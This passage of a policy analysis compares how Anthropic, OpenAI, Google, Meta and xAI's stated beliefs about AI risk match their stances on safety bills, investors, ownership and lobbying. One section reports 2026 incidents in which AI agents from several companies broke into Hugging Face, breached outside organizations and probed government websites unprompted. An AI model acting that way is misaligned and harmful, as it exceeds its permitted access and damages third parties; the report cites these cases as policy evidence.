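Musk has put far more money into politics than any of the other companies' leaders, but little of that spending is evidence of his views on AI policy. AP's *Musk backs away from MAGA after Republicans' midterm losses* puts his spending on Trump-aligned Republicans in the 2026 midterms at over $400 million, about half of it for one Senate candidate in Texas. The total is 20 times what Anthropic gave to a group backing candidates who favor AI safeguards. Musk said he wanted to keep the Senate Republican so that neither party would control the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2029, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk says he's "not MAGA"*. If that was his aim, the spending doesn't show that he opposes safety laws, but it does suggest that he ranks them below other goals, because he helped the party of a president who had just dismissed the need for AI guardrails.

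### SB 1047 and the rivalry with OpenAI

Musk had a motive for supporting SB 1047 besides safety. He sued OpenAI in 2024 over its departure from its nonprofit aims, and refiled the case in federal court three weeks before his post supporting the bill. The post also came five days after OpenAI's letter opposing it. His support could embarrass OpenAI, which was ahead of xAI, and perhaps slow it down.

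But the bill would have bound xAI too. That summer xAI was installing 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in Memphis. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would pass the bill's threshold of 10^26 calculations in about a month. OpenAI had already published a safety framework and xAI had not, so xAI would have had more work to do to comply.

Musk's response to SB 53 the next year is a better test of his motives. In August 2025 OpenAI was asking California for a way around the bill, and Musk could have embarrassed it again with another post, but he took no public position. Neither rivalry with OpenAI nor a belief in binding safety rules can fully explain his behavior, since both gave him a reason to speak. He had spent part of 2025 working for the Trump administration, which opposed state AI laws, and that may have made him more cautious, although he and Trump had fallen out by that summer.

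Musk's earlier record is the best evidence that his fear is sincere. He asked for regulation in 2014, when he had no AI laboratory to promote and OpenAI, his later rival, did not yet exist. In his 2024 post he claimed to have advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. Even if he had done so for only half that time, he would have started before any company had a frontier model to protect.

Musk's support for slowing down is more convenient for him. He backed a pause in 2023, a safety bill in 2024 and a slowdown in 2026, all while his company was trying to catch up. His support would be tested more clearly if xAI took the lead and he had to slow his own models first.

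### Who owns and controls xAI

xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that state law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to state records that CNBC found and MediaPost described in *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own public mission. He endorsed SB 1047 three months later, so dropping the legal commitment did not stop him from supporting regulation.

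xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX offered shares to the public in June, at a maximum of $162 each for retail investors in Europe (SpaceX, *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, 2026).

The company needed the money. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of that quarter. The company also warned investors that its AI plans would require substantial further spending.

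New shareholders can't overrule Musk, though. Before the offering he held 85.1% of the votes, Axios reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). His shares carry ten votes each and the right to elect a majority of the board. Because he controls the company, Nasdaq exempts it from some governance rules.

The organizational-separation explanation therefore fails its hoop test at xAI. Unlike Hassabis at Google, Musk both gives the warnings and has the power to order a letter in support of a bill, so he is responsible if xAI does less than his fears would require. Inattention is a separate possible explanation, since Musk runs several other companies and may not follow state legislation, but it is a weak one for someone who says the chance of disaster is at least one in ten.

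Musk also has a financial interest in Anthropic, a rival that pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Those payments made up about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. When Musk wrote that Amodei was right, he was agreeing with his largest customer. A real slowdown could reduce Anthropic's demand for computing power, but it could also give xAI time to finish Grok-5, its next model. Because these interests conflict, they don't predict whether he would favor pacing.

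### How to score silence

The scoring rule treats silence as neutral, but a company may be silent because it has no opinion, does not want to offend anyone, or lobbies in private. In one edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded "No publicly available information found" for xAI's position on preemption. A later edition changed this to "No public stance", which is a claim about the company rather than the result of a search.

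xAI had the lawyers to sue two states within four months, so it also had the resources to write a letter about SB 53, which makes its silence on the bill more informative. If a company's owner believes there is a 10 to 20% chance of disaster, one might reasonably expect the company to support some law to prevent it.

A second measure, B × (1 − P), could build this expectation into the score by counting missing support as well as opposition. For 2025, it gives xAI 1, Google 2 and Anthropic 0. But it also gives Anthropic 2 for August 2024, when the company told California's governor that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Qualified approval then scores the same as Google's support for preemption, which is plainly wrong. The original rule is safer, as long as readers don't take xAI's zero as evidence of good conduct.

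| Period | Belief | Policy | Gap | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Musk signed the pause letter; no company position on a law |
| 2024 | 1 | +1 (a strict coder: 0) | 0 | Musk's post supporting SB 1047 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No stance on SB 53, RAISE or preemption; signed the EU safety chapter |
| 2026 | 1 | 0 (a strict coder: −1) | 0 (or 1) | Patchwork argument against Colorado; "Dario is right"; White House accord |

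The 2024 score is generous, but OpenAI received +1 for Altman's Senate testimony, whereas Musk endorsed a specific bill while the legislature was still considering it. For 2026, the patchwork argument in the Colorado complaint is more naturally read as xAI's lawyers using whatever arguments might defeat that law, though a strict coder would read it as opposition to every state AI law, including those on catastrophic risk.

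## Do investors, ownership and internal structure explain the differences?

Nothing about how the five companies raise money, divide votes or organize their staff closely matches the gaps between their risk beliefs and their policy positions. Investor pressure, the most popular structural explanation, fails as a general rule, though it may help explain why a company softens a particular provision. Legal form explains very little, and organizational separation fits Google much better than it fits the others.

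The table sets the five cases side by side. Scores in parentheses are the ones a stricter coder might give.

| Company | Need for outside capital | Who controls the votes | Legal form | Who warns and who lobbies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High | Its founders, with a trust that elects most directors | Public benefit corporation | Amodei does both | 0 throughout (2 in July 2024; October 2026 disputed) |
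| OpenAI | High | A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation | For-profit company under a nonprofit; public benefit corporation since October 2025 | Altman warns and testifies; Kwon and later Lehane sign the letters | 0 in 2023; 2 in 2024; 1 (or 2) in 2025; 0 since spring 2026 |
| Google | Low | Page and Brin | Ordinary corporation | Hassabis warns; Walker sets out policy | 0 (or 1) in 2023; 1 from 2024 to May 2026; 0 (or 1) since |
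| Meta | Low until late 2025, rising since | Zuckerberg | Ordinary corporation | Zuckerberg speaks on both and plays down the risk | 0 in 2024; 1 since 2025 |
| xAI | High | Musk | Benefit corporation until May 2024; part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Musk warns; the company says little | 0 throughout (1 in 2026) |

Voting control can't explain much because it hardly varies. Outside shareholders can't outvote the insiders at any of the five companies. Anthropic described the newest arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before selling shares to the public. It said that a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders would receive a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders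 and employees together could overrule the trust. But the founders were to get their share only just before the offering, so it can't explain anything Anthropic said about SB 1047, SB 53 or the Illinois audits.

The table offers only weak evidence that a leader's voting control keeps a company's gap small. Zuckerberg and Musk control their companies and speak for them on AI risk, and neither company's gap has exceeded 1. OpenAI's gap reached 2 under Altman, who does not control its votes, but it then closed while his voting power stayed much the same. With this many attributes and only five companies, one or two attributes would probably come close to matching the gaps by chance.

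### Companies that need investors and companies that don't

Meta and Google both fought SB 1047 in 2024, when their advertising businesses could pay for their AI. Meta has since needed more outside money. In October 2025 it made a $27 billion financing deal with Blue Owl Capital for a data center in Louisiana, according to Newsmax's *Meta's Profit Hit by $16 Billion One-Time Tax Charge* (2025). A year later it announced a large sale of shares. Its policy score was −1 both before and after the deal.

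Anthropic, by contrast, had raised $141 billion by October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count, and in June of that year it asked for the federal government to have the power to block releases. xAI also needed a lot of capital in 2024, but Musk still supported SB 1047. So dependence on investors is neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to oppose regulation.

That rules out the simple explanation that taking investors' money leads AI companies to oppose regulation. Investors may still have influenced OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, when it was raising money and fighting state laws. An explanation that accounts for differences in what investors want might also work better.

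### Which investors, which customers and when

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had invested in both OpenAI and xAI by the summer of 2024, and it campaigned loudly against SB 1047. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that the firm had registered as a federal lobbyist the year before. OpenAI opposed the bill and Musk supported it. The firm held a small stake in each company and could not outvote Musk, so it may have had little influence over either. Still, the firm's investment in a company did not predict which side that company would take.

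Anthropic's share structure may have helped it fight preemption in 2025 while two of its largest investors, Amazon and Google, lobbied in favor. According to Anthropic's S-1, a class of non-voting shares belongs mainly to "strategic business partners", a description that fits both companies.

A partner without votes can still have leverage through its contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX by 2029. A supplier could in theory withhold capacity from a customer whose politics it disliked, but it would lose that customer's income, and Anthropic's public positions have not moved toward Amazon's.

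Customers may matter more than shareholders. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which have good reason to avoid AI agents that delete files or leak secrets. A reputation for caution helps it win those customers, and supporting safety laws is an easy way to build that reputation. Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, who have no obvious reason to care how it tests its models.

This version explains Anthropic's support for published safety plans and audits, which let a careful company prove that it is careful. It does not explain why Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block releases, since business customers lose their product when the government suspends a model. That risk is concentrated, because two customers, probably SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test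 Subjects*. Google also sells AI to businesses, through its cloud division, but it opposed SB 1047.

If investors matter most when a company is about to sell shares, positions should soften shortly before an offering. Four of the five companies sold shares to the public in 2026 or prepared to:

- Anthropic filed a draft for its offering in early June and proposed the power to block releases the same month. In October, weeks before the listing, it was showing Congress a draft bill with a much weaker version of that power.
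- OpenAI was preparing for a listing when it called for mandatory national rules in September.
- SpaceX, which owns xAI, offered shares in June. xAI took no position on catastrophic-risk laws before or after.
- Meta announced its share sale in October, and its opposition to binding rules did not change.

Only Anthropic's October draft fits the prediction. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, and the other two did not move.

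Anthropic's S-1 also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and nearly a third of its 335 pages describe risks of one kind or another, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem.

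Both readings are reasonable, but neither makes the S-1 good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a risk but can hardly sue one that lists too many, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Some of these disclosures are still informative. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its safety stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic thus admitted that its views could cost shareholders money. Investors who objected could decline to buy, so those who bought were probably more tolerant of those views than investors in general.

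Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was understating how much it would give up for safety. He read the S-1 to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only along with the rest of the industry. A month later, after the listing, Anthropic delayed its next training run on its own, which suggests he was right.

### Whether investors weaken positions without reversing them

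Investors might accept a company's general support for regulation and object only to the provisions that could cost them the most. The company would then back disclosure and audits without reservation but resist any power to stop its models. Anthropic's October draft came close to this, keeping a binding framework but allowing suspension only for an imminent catastrophe and with a federal judge's approval.

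Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day. At that rate, a three-week suspension of all its models would cost about $3.8 billion in revenue. A final order under the FRONTIER Act could last 90 days, which would cost about $16.4 billion if it covered every model Anthropic sold, and less if it covered only one. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could survive even the longer suspension, but the loss would be far larger than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

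Anthropic's contracts make such a loss more serious. The New Republic reports that the company has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade and can't cancel most of those agreements. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would still owe most of that money during a suspension, so it has reason to fear emergency powers even if no investor complains about them.

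So the weaker version of the investor-pressure explanation passes its hoop test at Anthropic, but it isn't the only explanation that does. Fear of a hostile administration abusing the power would have led to the same draft, and the government had made Anthropic suspend models a few months earlier. If Anthropic had given in to investors, it should also have stayed quiet after the listing, when it had public shareholders to please. Instead, Amodei called for stricter rules than he had asked for in June.

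OpenAI left the power to block releases out of its June blueprint, and a suspension would be expensive for it as well. But Google's proposed regulator could not stop a release either, and Google depends far less on investors. Any company that sells access to AI models loses money when it can't sell that access, so it has an ordinary commercial interest in avoiding such a power, even without outside pressure.

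### The missing smoking gun

No document or sworn testimony is publicly known in which an investor told any of the five companies what to say about a safety law, which would be the clearest evidence. The closest example concerns OpenAI's structure. SoftBank disclosed in 2025 that it could sharply cut its contribution to OpenAI's $40 billion round if the company did not restructure by the end of the year, and OpenAI restructured that October. Investors therefore do put conditions in writing when something matters enough to them.

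The lack of a similar condition about lobbying is only weak evidence against investor pressure, because companies rarely publish such agreements and executives can often guess what investors want without a letter. Investors can also fund political groups directly. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) lists Andreessen Horowitz among the main donors to the super PAC Leading the Future. A firm that can spend tens of millions of dollars this way has less need to influence policy through the companies it invests in.

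### What the lobbying totals leave out

Federal lobbying reports are the most regular public record of these companies' political work. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that they spent $2.11 million and $1.53 million in the third quarter. Over the nine months, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.8 million.

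Meta spent more than either of those totals in a single quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

Anthropic outspent OpenAI in all three quarters but has the stronger record on safety laws, so these totals don't measure opposition to regulation. Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's spending is a counterexample, unless its lobbyists privately asked for the opposite of what the company said in public. The October draft gives some reason to suspect they did, but even that draft would have regulated AI companies.

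The lobbying reports list subjects and bills but not the side a company took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes this and adds that readers need the companies' public positions and their comments on specific provisions to know what they wanted. For example, OpenAI listed "AI safety oversight" as a subject that quarter, which could cover a request for stricter audits or for none.

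Much of the money also goes to other issues. In the third quarter, Anthropic's lobbying covered children's online safety, export controls and the cost of electricity for data centers, among other subjects. OpenAI's included copyright and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Meta lobbies on privacy, digital taxes and content moderation. Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army*, an analysis of early 2024, found that Meta spent $7.64 million on lobbying in one quarter, including $315,000 on outside firms that lobbied on AI. Some of the $6.7 million it spent on its own staff also went to lobbying on AI, but Meta did not have to say how much. The AI bills Meta named dealt with labels, deceptive content and liability for what AI produces, not with catastrophes.

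Lobbying on AI policy includes requests for help as well as resistance to rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying for government support as much as against regulation.

Companies may choose between two legal definitions of lobbying when they report their spending. OpenAI and Anthropic used the same one, so their totals are comparable, but comparisons with companies that used the other are only approximate. The federal totals also leave out super PAC donations and state lobbying, although companies fought over most of the laws in this comparison at the state level.

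### Legal form

A company with a stated public purpose does not always support safety laws. In 2024, Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that includes such a purpose, and it gave SB 1047 qualified support. OpenAI opposed the bill, although it was then a for-profit company under a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, which is at least as strong a commitment on paper.

Anthropic and OpenAI can be compared more fairly after October 2025, when OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation. They then disagreed over the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed, but agreed on SB 315 and its audits. Musk endorsed SB 1047 after xAI had given up its public benefit status, which also suggests that corporate form matters little.

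This is likely because the duty is vague and hard to enforce. Directors must balance several interests, and a board could honestly conclude that either more or less regulation would benefit the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance those interests, so the public can't. The extra bodies that Anthropic and OpenAI created don't solve this problem. Anthropic's trust elects directors and OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but neither company needs its body's approval to send a lobbying letter.

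Founders who worry about AI may also be more likely to choose this form. If so, their worries would explain both the form and any support for safety laws, and the form itself would add nothing to the explanation.

### Separation between those who warn and those who lobby

Organizational separation doesn't explain Anthropic's case, for the same reason it doesn't explain xAI's, which is that the same person speaks on both risk and policy. Amodei writes the essays on catastrophe, and he signed the letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047. OpenAI is less clear, because Altman gives the warnings and other executives sign most of the policy letters. But they all work for one company with no parent, and Altman himself has asked Congress for both stricter and looser rules. OpenAI also had the largest undisputed gap in this comparison, a score of 2 in 2024, so a gap can exist without a parent company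 whose priorities differ from the laboratory's.

The July 2026 employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, gives a partial view of how staff and employers differ. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and wrote that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for an international slowdown, but *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

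A copy of the list from the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The table below gives the signatories from each company.

| Company | Signatories on July 28 | Senior signatories | Did the employer endorse the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei; co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan | Yes |
| OpenAI | 330 | Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki; chief research officer Mark Chen | Yes |
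| Google | 191 | DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; safety head Anca Dragan | No endorsement reported |
| Meta | 62 | Chief scientist Shengjia Zhao | No endorsement reported |
| xAI | None reported | None reported | No endorsement reported |

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, called xAI's absence conspicuous. He also reproduced a count made that evening by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Trask took the employee numbers from LinkedIn. His figure for Google, 10,219, was a small fraction of the company's workforce, but the signatories include people from its cloud business and other divisions, so the share of all Google employees who signed was far below 1.9%.

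According to Engadget, almost 400 Google employees signed a different letter earlier in 2026, in solidarity with Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. That is about twice as many as signed the pacing letter on its first day, so the low share doesn't mean that Google's staff are afraid to sign things. The organizers may have reached more people with the earlier letter, or Google's employees may care more about military use.

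Signatures from OpenAI employees are poor evidence of disagreement with management, because employees take little risk in signing a letter that their employer helped to write. Altman told reporters that the company had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The contrast was sharpest at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that on the day Zhao signed, Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist and its chief executive evidently see the danger differently, but Zuckerberg decides the company's policy, and it follows his stated view.

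The letter does not change any company's policy score, because it specifies no duties or penalties. A letter from September 2024 was a better test of whether employees wanted binding rules, because it concerned a specific bill. In it, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which their companies had opposed. The signatories were a small, self-selected group.

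Google remains the only company where separation explains something the other explanations don't: why its proposed regulator lacked the mandatory tests and coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's own plan. The explanation also predicts trouble over laws that affect a parent's other businesses. SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power, which Google does on a huge scale and Anthropic does not. However, the Future of Life Institute's summary of Google's objections concerns developers and innovation, so the cloud business may have had little to do with them.

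Google bought DeepMind in 2014, long before any legislature drafted a frontier AI law, so there is no period before the separation to compare with. The reorganization of August 2026, which moved Hassabis into the parent company, may provide a comparison. If the separation was the problem, Google should start asking for mandatory tests and a way to slow down. If it doesn't, a more likely explanation is that Pichai and the founders have heard Hassabis's arguments and disagree with them.

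## Do the companies' own reasons explain the differences?

When companies oppose a safety law, they usually say that it comes too early, uses the wrong tool, or binds them but not their rivals. These reasons explain much of Anthropic's record and a good part of OpenAI's since the spring of 2026. They explain much less of what OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, and very little of what Meta has done. Critics offer two other explanations, that companies talk themselves into convenient arguments and that they don't believe their own warnings.

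### The Massachusetts split

The closest available comparison is a dispute over one clause in a Massachusetts bill. In July 2026 the state Senate voted to require independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least every 120 days. Anthropic supported the clause, and OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarizes a report in The Information. All three companies accept that the risk is real, though Google says so less often.

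Anthropic campaigned for the rules before the vote. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) reported on a poll, sponsored by the company, in which 75% of Massachusetts voters supported the proposed regulation. The sponsorship makes the poll weak evidence of public opinion, but it shows that Anthropic wanted the bill to pass. The Senate's draft at the time was milder and only created a commission to consider whether developers should have to hire outside auditors, according to EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Anthropic also welcomed the stricter text that passed, calling it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (quoted in Ryan).

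OpenAI wrote to legislators on August 18 and 19, asking them to copy Illinois's annual audits instead. It later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), another summary of The Information's report. The company also argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators feared. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy work, told Ryan that Illinois's audit was like an annual car inspection, which checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He compared the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months.

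The comparison with cars doesn't help OpenAI much. An annual check of the brake lights is enough because carmakers must already build their cars to federal safety standards. Nobody has written such standards for frontier models, so there is a better case for inspecting them more thoroughly.

The argument about delay is harder to judge. The state could not use the findings to halt development, so the evaluations would not directly stop OpenAI from releasing a defensive model. They could still delay the release, because evaluators would need help from some of the same staff who prepare releases, and because a company might hold a model back if it expected a bad public report.

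OpenAI's letters also warned of "fragmented oversight". Differences between state laws are a serious problem when the laws contradict each other. In December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA gave the example, reported by Keith, of laws that require websites to verify their users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. The Massachusetts and Illinois measures don't conflict like this. A developer could obey both by having its models evaluated every 120 days and its compliance audited once a year. OpenAI's objection may be reasonable, but it is to the extra work of meeting both sets of requirements rather than to any contradiction between them.

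Google argued that no testing standards exist yet, so developers couldn't know what results to expect or whether they had complied. Trade groups had made much the same argument about the Illinois rules. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes TechNet's complaint that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The head of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, called the rules "all liability and no standards", according to an article reposted on SoylentNews.

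This is the strongest of the objections. Two competent evaluators could test whether the same model helps people make biological weapons and disagree about whether it is dangerous. But OpenAI and Google agreed to outside evaluation in Europe when they signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. The code addresses Google's problem by excusing a developer if no qualified evaluator is available. Massachusetts could copy that exception, but Google is not known to have asked for it.

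Disagreement over which policy tools to use explains the split better than the other explanations do. OpenAI had proposed in June that federally certified assessors examine developers, and Google had proposed that auditors start with a company's procedures and move on to its models once standards existed. Both proposals predate the Massachusetts clause, so neither company invented its objection in response to it. The proposals could still reflect a consistent preference for lighter rules.

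A collective action problem doesn't explain the split well, because the clause would bind all the leading developers at once. Investor pressure doesn't explain it well either, since Anthropic endorsed the strictest state proposal in the country when it was only months from its stock-market listing.

The dispute also lowers Google's policy score. The score was 0 after June 2026 because the known resistance to state laws since then came from a trade group. Google has now objected in its own name without backing a substitute of similar strength, so the stricter score of −1 fits better from September, which makes its gap 1. OpenAI's gap stays at zero because its federal blueprint includes mandatory evaluations before release.

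The clause may never become law. When The Information reported on the dispute in September, a committee of the two chambers still had to decide whether to keep it. Neither chamber held a roll call in the last full week of November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026).

### Whether evidence of danger changed anyone's mind

If companies oppose regulation because they think it is premature, their resistance should fall once AI shows dangerous abilities. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 tested this prediction. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of Meta's models had also hacked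 another company. By late September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but they showed that AI agents could attack outsiders without anybody telling them to. All five companies could read the same reports, so any company that had been waiting for evidence should have changed its policy position.

| Company | Position before July 2026 | Position from July to November 2026 | Change |
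|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Backed Illinois's audits and a federal power to block releases | Backed the Massachusetts evaluations; weaker draft bill in October; stricter principles in November | Stricter overall, with a retreat in October |
| OpenAI | Backed Illinois's audits; proposed federal evaluations without a veto | Asked California to strengthen SB 53; called for mandatory national rules; opposed the Massachusetts evaluations | Somewhat stricter |
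| Google | Proposed an industry-funded regulator | Opposed the Massachusetts evaluations | None visible |
| Meta | Opposed binding safety laws | Opposed a slowdown and an industry-run regulator | None |
| xAI | No position on catastrophic-risk laws | Musk endorsed a slowdown; still no company position on a law | Almost none |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI asked for stricter laws after the incidents than before, and both were already moving toward that position. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that both testified for the Illinois bill in the spring. At the same hearing, Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI Project testified that three leading developers had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. So a company that was waiting for evidence already had some before July.

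Two other things were pushing companies toward regulation at the time. The first was the Trump administration's improvised controls on their models. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Politico report from late June, before the attack on Hugging Face, in which executives at frontier AI companies complained about these controls. They considered them more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and wanted a formal framework. The second was the election, in which more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A company that expected voters to punish the industry had reason to ask for rules whatever it thought of AI's dangers.

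The shock was also stronger for some companies than for others. If evidence alone changed companies' positions, it shouldn't matter much whose agents caused the damage, but if companies were protecting their reputations, those whose agents were involved should have changed their positions most. OpenAI and Anthropic had well-known incidents and changed their positions, while Google and xAI had none on that scale and didn't. This supports the reputation explanation, but Meta also had an incident and didn't change its position, and Anthropic was getting stricter anyway.

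OpenAI's behavior that August is the most revealing. About a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it wrote to Massachusetts opposing frequent outside evaluations. A few days later, it asked California to require more monitoring of models during training, most of which a developer would presumably do itself. The incident seems to have made OpenAI more willing to accept duties it would carry out itself, but no more willing to let outsiders in a second state evaluate its models.

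So the argument that regulation is premature explains Anthropic's position well, since Anthropic said in 2024 roughly when it might accept stricter rules and later accepted them. OpenAI objected in 2024 to states as regulators rather than to the timing, so the argument explains its position poorly. Google's complaint about missing standards is a form of the same argument. It would be more convincing if Google had said what standards would be good enough, who should write them, and by when.

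### Whether each company backs a comparable alternative

A company that objects only to a particular policy should be able to name another that would constrain it about as much. It should also support the policy when legislators remove the feature it objected to.

Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft in November 2026. The table below combines their findings on the first four companies with those companies' records on specific bills.

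| Company | Main rules it resisted | What it proposes instead | Similar strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 1047 before amendment; the first RAISE Act | A federal agency that tests models and can block releases | Yes, since June 2026 |
| OpenAI | SB 1047; SB 53; the Massachusetts evaluations | Mandatory federal evaluations and annual audits, with no power to block | Not in 2024 or 2025; roughly since June 2026 |
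| Google | SB 1047; the Massachusetts evaluations | Self-certification to an industry-funded body, with audits of procedures | No |
| Meta | SB 1047; the RAISE Act, through trade groups; review before release | Partly trained models and technical staff lent to the government | No |
| xAI | None aimed at catastrophic risk | Nothing | Doesn't apply |

The companies don't rank in the same order on every issue. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI both want industry-wide whistleblower protections, and that OpenAI and Google address a broader set of risks than Anthropic does. The largest disagreement was over whether anyone should be able to slow or stop development.

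Microsoft's 2023 proposal is evidence that large, diversified companies don't always want weak rules. It would have required one license to deploy a powerful model and another for the data centers that train one, which is stricter than anything Google or Meta now suggests. But OpenAI was also asking for licensing in 2023 and dropped that position within about a year, so the proposal is a poor guide to what Microsoft would accept today.

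The comparison uses what companies publish, so it misses what they ask for in private, such as Anthropic's weaker October draft.

Bills that changed over time test the companies' stated reasons better than published proposals do. Anthropic viewed SB 1047 more favorably after legislators narrowed its enforcement, and it endorsed SB 53, which left out the duties Anthropic had found too prescriptive. We would expect this pattern if the company's disagreement was really over policy instruments.

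OpenAI did not behave this way in 2025. One of its main complaints the year before had been about a state agency deciding how safe a model must be. SB 53 had no such agency, yet OpenAI still asked for a way around the bill. It came to support state legislation only in 2026, when it backed an Illinois law with an audit requirement that SB 53 lacked. A company that objected to state regulation as such would have liked the Illinois law less than SB 53. The most natural reading is that OpenAI changed its view of state laws for reasons that had little to do with the bills' wording.

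### Whether companies would accept a rule that binds everyone

The collective-action explanation is the kindest to the companies, because it allows them to want strict rules while opposing the ones on offer. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a safety rule costs a company 2 units to obey, and being the only one bound by it costs another 5 in lost business. Suppose the company values the reduction in risk at 1 if it alone is bound and at 4 if everybody is. Then:

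Bound alone: 1 − 2 − 5 = −6

All bound: 4 − 2 = 2

A company that refuses to act alone because of its rivals should support a common rule. If it opposes that too, it must think the reduction in risk isn't worth the burden of obeying. It can't blame its rivals, because they would carry the same burden.

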